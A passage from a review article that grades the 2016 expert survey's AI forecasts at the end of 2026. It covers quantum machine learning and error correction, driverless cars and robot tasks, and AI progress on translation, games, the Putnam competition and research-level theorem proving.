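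This pattern holds in the known examples but has not been proven, and Cerezo and colleagues allowed for exceptions. A good choice of starting angles could avoid the flat regions of a circuit that is hard to simulate. But researchers who propose a quantum network now have to show that it is both trainable and hard to simulate, whereas earlier work had usually shown only one of the two.

### Why a quadratic speed-up is not enough

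Many proposed applications rely on a quadratic speed-up. Grover's algorithm, for example, finds an item among a million possibilities with about a thousand evaluations of a function, instead of up to a million. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, calculated when such a speed-up would give a practical advantage.

"Disentangling Hype from Practicality: On Realistically Achieving Quantum Advantage" (2023) describes a hypothetical future quantum computer with 10,000 error-corrected qubits that takes 10 microseconds per gate. Multiplying two 10-bit numbers, the main part of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication, takes 200 gates in a row, or 2 milliseconds. The machine has room for 21 multipliers, so it performs about 10,500 multiplications a second. A specialized chip made with the technology of Nvidia's A100 from 2020 could perform 550 trillion a second,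 about 52 billion times as many.

If the quantum computer needs N evaluations and the ordinary chip N², the two take equally long when N is 52 billion. Even if each evaluation involves only one multiplication, the quantum computer needs 58 days to reach that point. For a larger speed-up, in which the ordinary chip needs N^k evaluations, the general formula is:

N at break-even = (52 billion)^(1/(k − 1))

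The table applies this formula to a function with a single multiplication and to a slightly more realistic one with a thousand.

| Speed-up | Quantum evaluations at break-even | Time with 1 multiplication | Time with 1,000 multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (k = 2) | 52 billion | 58 days | 160 years |
| Cubic (k = 3) | 230,000 | 22 seconds | 6 hours |
| Quartic (k = 4) | 3,700 | 0.4 seconds | 6 minutes |

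A quadratic speed-up is therefore nearly worthless, while a quartic one could be very useful. The calculation favours the quantum computer, because it ignores several sources of overhead and compares the machine with only one chip. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) had reached a similar conclusion about the two speed-ups. *Quantum algorithms* (2023) cites a study in which the ordinary computing needed to correct errors was enough to cancel the quantum computer's advantage.

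The main assumption that favors the ordinary chip is that it can perform all its multiplications in parallel. If it had to perform them one at a time, a quadratic speed-up would allow functions with several thousand operations. That exception does little for machine learning, since neural networks became so successful partly because their arithmetic runs in parallel.

The loading problem would still apply to a quartic speed-up, such as the one that remains over Tang's methods. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their quantum computer could read a gigabit per second, one ten-thousandth of an A100's rate. Reading GPT-3's 175 billion parameters once, at 16 bits each, would take it 47 minutes, compared with 0.3 seconds on an A100, and training involves reading them again at every step. They conclude that quantum computers will be practical for problems that involve a lot of computation but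 little data, especially in chemistry and materials science. Training a language model requires a lot of computation, but it also requires a lot of data.

### Claims of quantum advantage

Quantum advantage means a quantum computer does something no ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time. In 2019, Google claimed it for Sycamore, a 53-qubit processor. The task was to run a random circuit and output strings of bits with the right probabilities, which has almost no practical use but is hard to simulate. Sycamore produced a million strings in 200 seconds, and Google estimated that the Summit supercomputer would take 10,000 years.

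Sycamore's output was very noisy, scoring about 0.002 on a scale where random strings score 0 and a perfect machine scores 1. A classical simulation therefore only had to match that score. *Quantum Advantage* (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) reports that better ways of ordering the calculation cut the estimated simulation time from 10,000 years to 195 days, and that a later group ran a simulation in about five days, although its strings were not independent of each other.

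In *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) finally beat Sycamore using 1,432 Nvidia A100 chips. They produced three million independent strings in 86 seconds, with about the same score as Sycamore, which had taken 600 seconds. They performed only 0.03% of the full calculation and kept the strings with the highest calculated probabilities, which raised the score about sevenfold. They also claimed to have beaten Sycamore on energy, but their figures don't show this. The chips used 13.7 kilowatt-hours, compared with 4.3 for Sycamore's cooling water, and the paper gives no figure for the rest of Sycamore's equipment.

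D-Wave made a similar claim in 2025, for a task of more scientific interest. Its annealer simulated how disordered magnetic materials change over time. According to Kshetrimayum and colleagues, D-Wave estimated that matching the largest results would take the Frontier supercomputer millions of years and about as much electricity as the world uses in a year.

That estimate assumed one classical method, and other methods did much better. Mauron and Carleo (2025), in *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, simulated up to 128 qubits on one of the lattices with errors below 7%, which was at least as accurate as existing quantum hardware. Another group simulated more than 300 qubits with a method whose computing requirements grow only in proportion to the number of qubits. D-Wave replied in *Comment on* (2025) that such results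 had narrowed its claim but not overturned it, because they covered only some of the lattices and durations it had tested.

By September 2026, most of D-Wave's claim of quantum advantage had been challenged. In *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo*, Wiersema (2026) came close to the accuracy of D-Wave's annealer on examples of all four types of lattice he studied, including a large one that no other method of this type had managed to simulate accurately. His simulations covered durations of 7 and 20 nanoseconds, while D-Wave's experiment went up to 40.

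### Error correction from Willow to Helios

Google's Willow processor, announced in December 2024, mattered more for its error correction than for its speed. It has 105 qubits, and its logical error rate roughly halved each time Google enlarged the error-correcting code. This was the first convincing demonstration on a superconducting processor that adding qubits can make a quantum memory more reliable.

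Other types of hardware followed. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) reports that a Harvard team combined the main elements of error-corrected computing in a system of 448 atoms, also with errors below the threshold. The team expects a very large machine to need millions of qubits. QuEra (2025), a company that works with the team, reports that researchers kept an array of 3,000 atoms running for over two hours by replacing atoms as they were lost.

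The best result so far comes from Helios, a machine built by the American company Quantinuum that uses 98 electrically charged atoms as qubits. In October 2026, its logical memory had about five errors in a million rounds of checking, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*, compared with 772 for Willow in similar tests. Each enlargement of the code cut errors about 12-fold, so Quantinuum needs far fewer extra qubits than Google for the same gain in reliability.

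But storing information is easier than computing with it. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports an error rate of about seven in 100,000 for a simple operation between two logical qubits, more than ten times the rate for memory. The best code also used 37 physical qubits for each logical one, so Helios has room for only two such logical qubits, and known useful applications would need around 100.

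Companies also report much larger numbers of logical qubits, but with weaker protection. Infleqtion obtained 30 from only 80 physical qubits in September 2026. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago claimed quantum advantage with 70 logical qubits, whose error rates were a tenth of those of the physical qubits. The computation took 15 minutes and used a version of the random-circuit task that lets researchers check how accurate the output is. This answers one long-standing objection to such experiments, but it doesn't make the task useful. It is too early to say whether IBM's result will last, since Sycamore's record took almost five years to fall.

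Quantinuum (2026) plans to make Apollo, a fully error-corrected machine, available by 2029. IBM plans one with 200 logical qubits for the same year. Quantinuum projects that 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion operations would require about 30,000 physical qubits. At that ratio, Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical computer would need three million physical qubits and would still be too slow to benefit from a quadratic speed-up.

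### What AI and quantum computing have done for each other

The strongest case for quantum machine learning involves data that are already quantum. In 2022, Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues showed that a quantum computer can learn some properties of a physical system from exponentially fewer experiments if it stores several copies of the system's state and measures them together. They demonstrated the advantage with up to 40 qubits on a Google processor. The data arrive as quantum states, so they don't have to be loaded from ordinary memory. The method could help physicists and chemists, but it has little relevance to text or photographs.

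For ordinary data, the evidence is more theoretical. In 2021, researchers at IBM and Berkeley proved that a quantum computer can learn to classify certain numbers that no efficient classical method can, assuming that a well-known problem in cryptography is as hard as it seems. They had built the dataset around that problem, so the proof shows that an advantage is possible, not that it occurs in data people care about. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) warns that large theoretical speed-ups describe how the computation required grows with the size of a problem, and don't by themselves imply that a quantum computer will be faster at any particular size.

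No leading AI model is known to have benefited from quantum hardware. Developers train and run these models on conventional chips, and AI's abilities would have grown just as much since 2016 without quantum computers.

AI has been more useful to quantum computing than quantum computing has been to AI. The checks in an error-correcting code produce a pattern of warnings, and a program called a decoder works out which errors most probably caused it. Neural networks suit this task because a simulator can supply as many labelled examples as they need. In 2024, Google DeepMind presented AlphaQubit, a decoder based on the transformer. On data from Sycamore, it made 6% fewer mistakes than the most accurate earlier method and 30% fewer than a faster one. However, it was too slow to keep up with a superconducting processor, which runs about a million rounds of checks per second.

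Quantinuum now includes AI decoders in its error-correction system. AI has also helped design circuits. Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted discovery halved the number of physical gates Infleqtion needs for one important logical operation.

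## Self-driving vehicles and robots since 2016

In the 2016 survey, machine learning researchers thought a laundry-folding robot was more than twice as likely to exist within ten years as a program that could write a good history essay. Instead, essay writing came first. Chatbots were writing such essays by 2023, while the best-known laundry robots of 2025 still worked much more slowly than people.

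The table gives the median forecasts that AI Impacts reported for five physical tasks. Each column covers one of the survey's two wordings, and different people answered each one.

| Task | Chance within ten years | Years until an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Working as a truck driver | 50% | 10 |
| Working as a surgeon | 5% | 30 |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 55% | 5.5 |
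| Assembling any LEGO set with non-specialized robot hardware | 57.5% | 10 |
| Beating the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | 30% | 10 |

The first two are whole occupations, which machines would have to do better and more cheaply than people. The others only had to be feasible for a leading laboratory.

### Driverless cars

Car companies were more confident than the researchers. In August 2016, Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021. A month later, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In October, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

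None of this happened on time, and Ford gave up on its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Tesla now runs the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin and Dallas. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* says the company hasn't made clear how many of those miles had a human supervisor.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, is far ahead. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles through the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars drove only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, nearly always with a trained operator on board.

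Waymo had about 4,000 cars in May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) puts its total after that expansion at 14 cities. Other counts from November range from 13 to 15.

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

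| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but other researchers can repeat the calculations because the crash reports are public. Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers because police never hear about some 32% of their injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction, but it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had.

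The human rate also includes drunk drivers and old cars. The age of the cars explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers, at least for insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Nobody has the mileage data to make the same comparison with sober drivers. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

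US regulators recorded about 120 crashes of automated vehicles a month in early 2026, up from 85 in 2025. But the number of cars grew too, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Many of these crashes were also minor. In 41% of those Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

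### Freeways and trucks

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have had more trouble. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere. The suspension affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

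Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software sometimes failed to recognize construction zones and closed ramps, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. A fix for school buses may also have failed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the illegal passes of stopped buses happened after Waymo updated the software. Waymo said it had received no citations for such passes since March. Crash statistics don't include a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, so a low crash rate doesn't rule out dangerous mistakes.

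Trucks spend most of their time on freeways. Aurora, the best-known American developer of driverless trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driver in 2025. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the company plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and have 30,000 on US highways by 2030. To meet the 2030 target, its fleet would have to more than triple every year. The promises made in 2016 are a good reason to treat such plans with caution.

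The forecast for truck drivers had an even chance of coming true but probably did not. A truck that drives itself between two depots on a familiar route does the longest part of the job. Drivers also secure loads, inspect the vehicle, deal with breakdowns and back into crowded yards, and a machine would have to do all of this more cheaply than they do.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

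Fatal crashes are so rare that even a very dangerous car could seem safe for years. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to rule this out. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a car with the same rate, the probability of getting through one mile without a death is

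R = 1 − 0.0000000109

and the probability of getting through n miles is R^n. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than this, n must be large enough that a car with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of a perfect record:

R^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) = −2.996 / (−1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove a car safe before its release.

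Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in less than a year and a half, and its total must have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026. But the calculation requires a record without any deaths, and Waymo cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both, someone ran into a Waymo from behind. The human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair test has to count these as well. RAND's more general formula, which allows for failures, gives these distances:

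| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

With two deaths, Waymo would reach the required distance around the end of 2027 at its current pace, if nobody else died. The national rate is an imperfect benchmark for city taxis, because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare fatality rates. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same formula requires only about 14 million miles without a serious injury. Waymo could therefore show an improvement in serious injuries years before it could show one in deaths.

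Measuring the fatality rate precisely takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating a rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 96 observed deaths, which means driving 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND's requirements of billions of miles relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which RAND calculated without that distribution. It matters most for a car much safer than human drivers, because that car's advantage could be shown after a handful of deaths and several hundred million miles.

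There is also evidence besides mileage. A safety researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out that nobody would put a car on the road without other reasons to trust it, and that road miles add to this earlier confidence. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The value of such evidence depends on how realistic the simulator is.

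### Running, laundry, LEGO and surgery

Running was the only one of the three narrow tasks that robots mastered, although it had the lowest probability. In April 2026, a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human record. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours and 40 minutes. At the Honor robot's average pace, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, while the human road record is 12 minutes and 49 seconds. The robots had their own lane, and nobody staged the race that the survey described. But a robot that can keep up this pace for 21 km could almost certainly win over 5 km, so the task was feasible just before the ten years ended.

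Robots can fold laundry, but slowly. In 2022, a two-armed system from Berkeley called SpeedFolding took just under two minutes on average to fold a crumpled garment, and succeeded 93% of the time. The company Physical Intelligence later taught robots to take clothes out of a dryer and fold them, and in 2025 it showed one folding unfamiliar clothes in a home it had not been trained in. The folds were good enough for most households, but a shop employee folds a shirt in a fraction of the time, so these demonstrations don't meet the survey's standard.

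In 2025, another company, Generalist AI, showed general-purpose robot arms copying small structures that a person had just built from LEGO bricks. This meets the forecast's condition about hardware. The requirement to build "any LEGO set" is far harder to meet, because a set can have thousands of pieces, some of them tiny or flexible, and one misplaced piece can spoil everything built on top of it. If a robot places each piece correctly 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it finishes a 500-piece set less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% per piece, it succeeds 61% of the time. Nothing shown so far comes close enough to assume that a laboratory could build a robot that meets this requirement. The lack of a demonstration doesn't settle the forecast, though, since a laboratory might be able to build one and have no reason to.

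The low probability for surgeons was right. Most robots that hospitals use are instruments that a surgeon controls by hand. In the most impressive independent operation, in 2025, a Johns Hopkins University robot carried out a 17-step part of gallbladder removal on eight organs taken from dead pigs. It completed all eight without human help, although it was slower than a surgeon. Operating on a living patient is harder because the patient breathes and bleeds, and a surgeon also decides whether to operate and what to do when something goes wrong.

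### Why physical tasks took longer than language

Robots have probably advanced more slowly than language models mainly because they have less training data. People had already written trillions of words before anyone trained a language model, but they had not recorded the forces and finger positions they used in tasks such as folding shirts. Robot developers have to create such data, usually by having people steer robots through a task repeatedly. Physical Intelligence trained its first general model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of this data. Someone reading at 250 words a minute would need about 70 million hours, or 7,000 times as long, to read Chinchilla's training text. The comparison is rough because an hour of robot data contains more information than an hour of reading.

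Running was easier for robots to learn than handling objects because developers could replace most real data with simulation. A simulator can calculate fairly accurately how rigid legs push against the ground. In 2021, researchers in Zurich trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once, and the robots learned to walk on flat ground in a few minutes. Handling skills learned in a simulator carry over less well to real robots, because cloth bends in countless ways and the friction between a finger and a small brick is hard to predict.

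Developers of self-driving cars have plenty of data on ordinary driving but too little on unusual situations. Suppose a police officer directs traffic around a flooded street once in every million miles of driving. Google's cars would have encountered this about once between 2009 and 2015, while Waymo's current fleet would encounter it about every other day. A company with a larger fleet finds gaps in its software much faster, but it can hardly put thousands of cars on the road until it has fixed most of them. The problems with construction zones and school buses show that a software update may not fix a gap even after the company has found it.

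Physical tasks also require far more reliability. A language model that completes half of its tasks can be useful because someone can check the results and discard the failures, but no one can undo a crash. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have a serious crash about once every 4.8 million miles, or every 190,000 hours at 25 mph. A self-driving car that had a serious crash every 1,000 hours would seem excellent in a demonstration but would be almost 200 times as dangerous as a human driver.

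Robot hardware can't improve as quickly as software. A laboratory can run many copies of a language model at once, but a physical robot folds one shirt at a time and wears out its motors as it works. Cheaper computation helps train the robot's neural network but doesn't improve its hands, gearboxes or batteries.

### Whether robots will follow the path of language models

Many robotics companies now think that scarce data is a temporary problem. They start with a network that has already learned from text and images, and train it further to output movements. In 2023, Google's RT-2, built this way, succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier model that had learned almost entirely from robot data. Because RT-2 had learned from the web what many objects are, it could pick up ones that no robot had handled during training.

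Some evidence also suggests that more robot data brings steady gains. Physical Intelligence tested a later model in homes it had never seen. The more homes the training data covered, the better the model did, and with about 100 it nearly matched a model trained in the test homes. In November 2025, Generalist AI reported that it had collected 270,000 hours of data, 27 times as much as π0 had, and that its model's prediction error fell as a power law as the data increased, as in language models. But the company published the result itself, and a lower prediction error doesn't show which tasks a robot will be able to do.

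The best-known sceptic is Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Brooks (2017) argued that people misjudge machines because they treat them like other people. Someone who sees a person do one task well can usually guess what else that person can do, but a video of a robot doing one task well doesn't show what else the robot can do. He also cited the rule that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. GPS is an example of long-run underestimation, since its first satellites were launched in 1978 and the US government nearly cancelled the project several times before it became indispensable. So far, people have overestimated driverless cars, which is consistent with the first half of the rule.

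In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he objects more specifically that companies are collecting the wrong data. Human hands have about 17,000 touch sensors, and people with numb fingertips take several times as long to light a match, even though they can see what they are doing. Most robot training data consists of video and joint positions, with little or no information about touch. If dexterity depends on touch, more hours of the same recordings won't teach it to robots.

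The laundry robots are evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because they learned to handle cloth mainly from cameras. But a robot can grip cloth too hard or a centimetre off and still fold it, whereas fitting a small LEGO piece takes the right force in the right place. If Brooks's objection is right, models trained on video will keep improving at folding and clearing tables but struggle with small parts, tools and living tissue. The companies expect more data to solve these tasks too, and the demonstrations so far are too few and too carefully chosen to show who is right.

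## The 2016 forecasts graded at the end of 2026

The 2016 survey's ten-year forecasts were for mid-2026. They concern what a leading laboratory could have built within a year, so a system that appeared in the autumn of 2026 can still count, even if nobody uses it.

### Two gradings from 2023

Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded the survey's 32 narrow tasks six and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had achieved ten of them and estimated that respondents had expected about nine by then. Alexander's 2023 table lists the same ten and adds the high-school history essay.

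Levermore also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of how good a set of probabilities was:

Brier score = mean of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% adds 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes worsen the score most. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who gives 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

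The respondents scored 0.21. Levermore considered this slight evidence that they were good forecasters, because the score would have been worse if they had expected every task 1.5 times later (0.27) or sooner (0.29). But someone who gave every task a probability of 31%, the share of tasks that had been achieved, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but a score of 0.21 doesn't require much knowledge of individual tasks.

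Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, which gave a score of 0.31. He concluded that respondents had some idea of which areas would advance fastest. He shuffled only once, however, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. By this measure, the respondents did better than chance in 2023, but by less than his comparison suggests.

### The 29 tasks that don't need a robot

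The table gives the median probability for each task and a verdict as of late 2026. "Disputed" means that the evidence does not fully meet the exact wording or that there is no suitable comparison with people. The more likely answer follows each "disputed" verdict.

| Task | Ten-year probability | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document, as well as a team of experts | 20% | Disputed, probably not met | In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro translated English into Kalamang, a rare language, about as well as one person with the same grammar book. The task is to translate into English and match a team. |
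| Translate speech after learning the language from subtitled films | 30% | Met | In 2022, Google Translate added 24 languages using only text in those languages. Subtitled films can supply such text and train speech recognition. |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 50% | Met | In a 2024 comparison, GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior professional translators. |
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators | 40% | Disputed, probably not met | In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision. |
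| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 65% | Met | OpenAI's Whisper did at least as well as people in a 2024 test, even in pub noise. |
| Read aloud so well that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 50% | Disputed, probably met | In a 2025 study, ordinary listeners took copied voices for real ones almost as often as they recognized real voices. They weren't experts. |
| Answer simple factual questions from the internet better than an expert | 50% | Met | Chatbots with web search do this routinely. |
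| Answer open-ended factual questions in the same way | 50% | Met | The same systems do this too. |
| Give good answers to questions without a definite answer | 40% | Met | Both gradings of 2023 accepted this. |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 25% | Met | In 2023, GPT-4 earned the top grade in the AP US History exam, which includes essays. |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals, and generate them | 5% | Disputed, probably met | AI settled many open problems in 2026, but people chose the problems. |
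| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 5% | Met | A program proved all 12 problems of the December 2025 contest. |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than in training | 50% | Disputed, probably met | Models write programs that sort lists of any length, but their training text contained such programs. |
| Write simple, readable Python code, such as quicksort | 50% | Met | Language models have done this since 2021. |
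| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 20% | Met | In 2022, a program recovered Newton's law of gravity from planetary motion. By 2025, agents could find simple laws by experimenting in simulations. |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 50% | Met | Both gradings of 2023 accepted this. |
| Recognize a new object after seeing one picture of it | 25% | Disputed, probably met | Models can find an object in new photographs from one example, but no broad comparison with people is known. |
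| Turn a short video into a 3D scene seen from new angles | 50% | Met | Neural rendering methods introduced in 2020 could show realistic flights through whole houses by 2023. |
| Beat the best Go players after about 50,000 games | 10% | Not met | Even KataGo, an unusually efficient program, trained on about four million games. |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from a video of the screen | 70% | Not met | DeepMind's AlphaStar received lists of units instead of video, and it didn't reach the level of the very best players. |
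| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes | 25% | Not met | Models have finished some slow games, but nothing similar is known for games picked at random. |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 90% | Not met | Both gradings of 2023 found this unmet, and no win is known since. |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 50% | Met | DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in all 57 standard games in 2020. |
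| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 40% | Disputed, probably not met | The standard test of fast learning allows two hours of play. |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 70% | Met | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019. |
| Explain a game program's moves to a layman | 30% | Disputed, probably met | Chatbots' explanations feel complete, but may not give the program's real reasons. |
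| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 27.5% | Disputed, probably met | A song made largely with AI topped Spotify's Swedish chart in January 2026, but people helped to produce it. |
| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | 60% | Disputed, probably met | In a 2025 survey, 97% of listeners couldn't reliably pick out AI songs, but they weren't judging one artist. |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 1% | Not met | No AI-written book is known to have come close. |

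Fourteen tasks have been met, five have not, and ten are disputed. Some verdicts depend on small differences in wording. For example, both 2023 gradings counted the task on all Atari games as unmet, although Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark three years earlier. Alexander's table describes the task as beating the best human players, but AI Impacts had asked only about professional game testers, whose scores were used for that benchmark. Counting the task as met also requires taking "all Atari games" to mean the 57 that researchers normally use, though there are hundreds of others.

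The exact wording can also count against AI. Alexander accepted ChatGPT's answers to factual questions in 2022, but the survey required a system to find its answers on the internet, which ChatGPT could not yet do. The poker task is less strict than it sounds, because luck can decide a single tournament and many players are therefore good enough to win the World Series. All three of Alexander's judges accepted that Pluribus had met the requirement.

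### The Putnam competition

The Putnam is a six-hour contest for North American undergraduates, with 12 problems worth 10 points each. Respondents who saw the survey's other wording gave AI an even chance of matching the contest's best entrants by 2051, 35 years after the survey.

In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student had scored 90. That result alone is weak evidence, because the problems had been public for almost a year and the company arranged the grading. Axiom, an American start-up, ran a better test by trying its program on the new problems of December 2025. The program eventually proved all 12 in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Some proofs took longer than the contest allows, but the survey had set no time limit.

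Results from other contests confirm that this was not luck. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students in July 2026. A year earlier, leading models had won gold but failed the hardest problem.

### Theorems fit for a top journal

The forecast about theorems is harder to grade because it contains several conditions. AI must prove theorems good enough for a top journal, do so routinely and without help, and come up with the theorems itself.

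Few people would have called this feasible at the beginning of 2026. Scientific American reported mixed results that winter from First Proof, a test with research-level problems, although AI probably couldn't have solved even a few of them months earlier. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented results on ten long-standing problems, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computation at the company's prices. OpenAI's model produced the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated the proofs into Lean.

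In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an even bigger result, a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described the result as massive but controversial. A group led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof and the written paper did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

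A Lean check shows that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove. Five outside physicists checked the formal statement for OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, is consistent. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted the result on 10 November, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The proof settles only the first half of the Yang–Mills Millennium Prize problem.

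The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had the most thorough checks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof within a day. Rubinstein ran his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and two independently written programs accepted all the parts they examined. There is little doubt that AI can help prove theorems worthy of a top journal. But Alpöge had worked on the problem with Claude for months, so this result doesn't show that AI can prove such theorems alone.

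The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October are better evidence of routine, independent work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and took about three hours of computation on average. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing for about 9% of them. Mathematicians would consider that a very high rate for open problems.

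The true rate is probably lower. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI chose which results to publish and kept the prompts private. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), a commentary by a mathematician, adds that the company has retracted some of the papers because of mistakes. But even if half the families were wrong, almost 200 would remain.

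The verdict is "disputed" because of the last condition, that AI must generate the theorems itself. People posed the 4,000 problems. The mathematician in the CNA commentary doubts that current models could have asked the questions that led to compressed sensing, the mathematics that made MRI scans much faster. But that is a high standard, and many papers in good journals sharpen a known bound or extend a known result. Some of the manuscripts also contain consequences of the main result that the model may well have formulated itself. The survey's condition requires only a system that chooses such theorems and proves them, and a leading laboratory could probably build one within a year.

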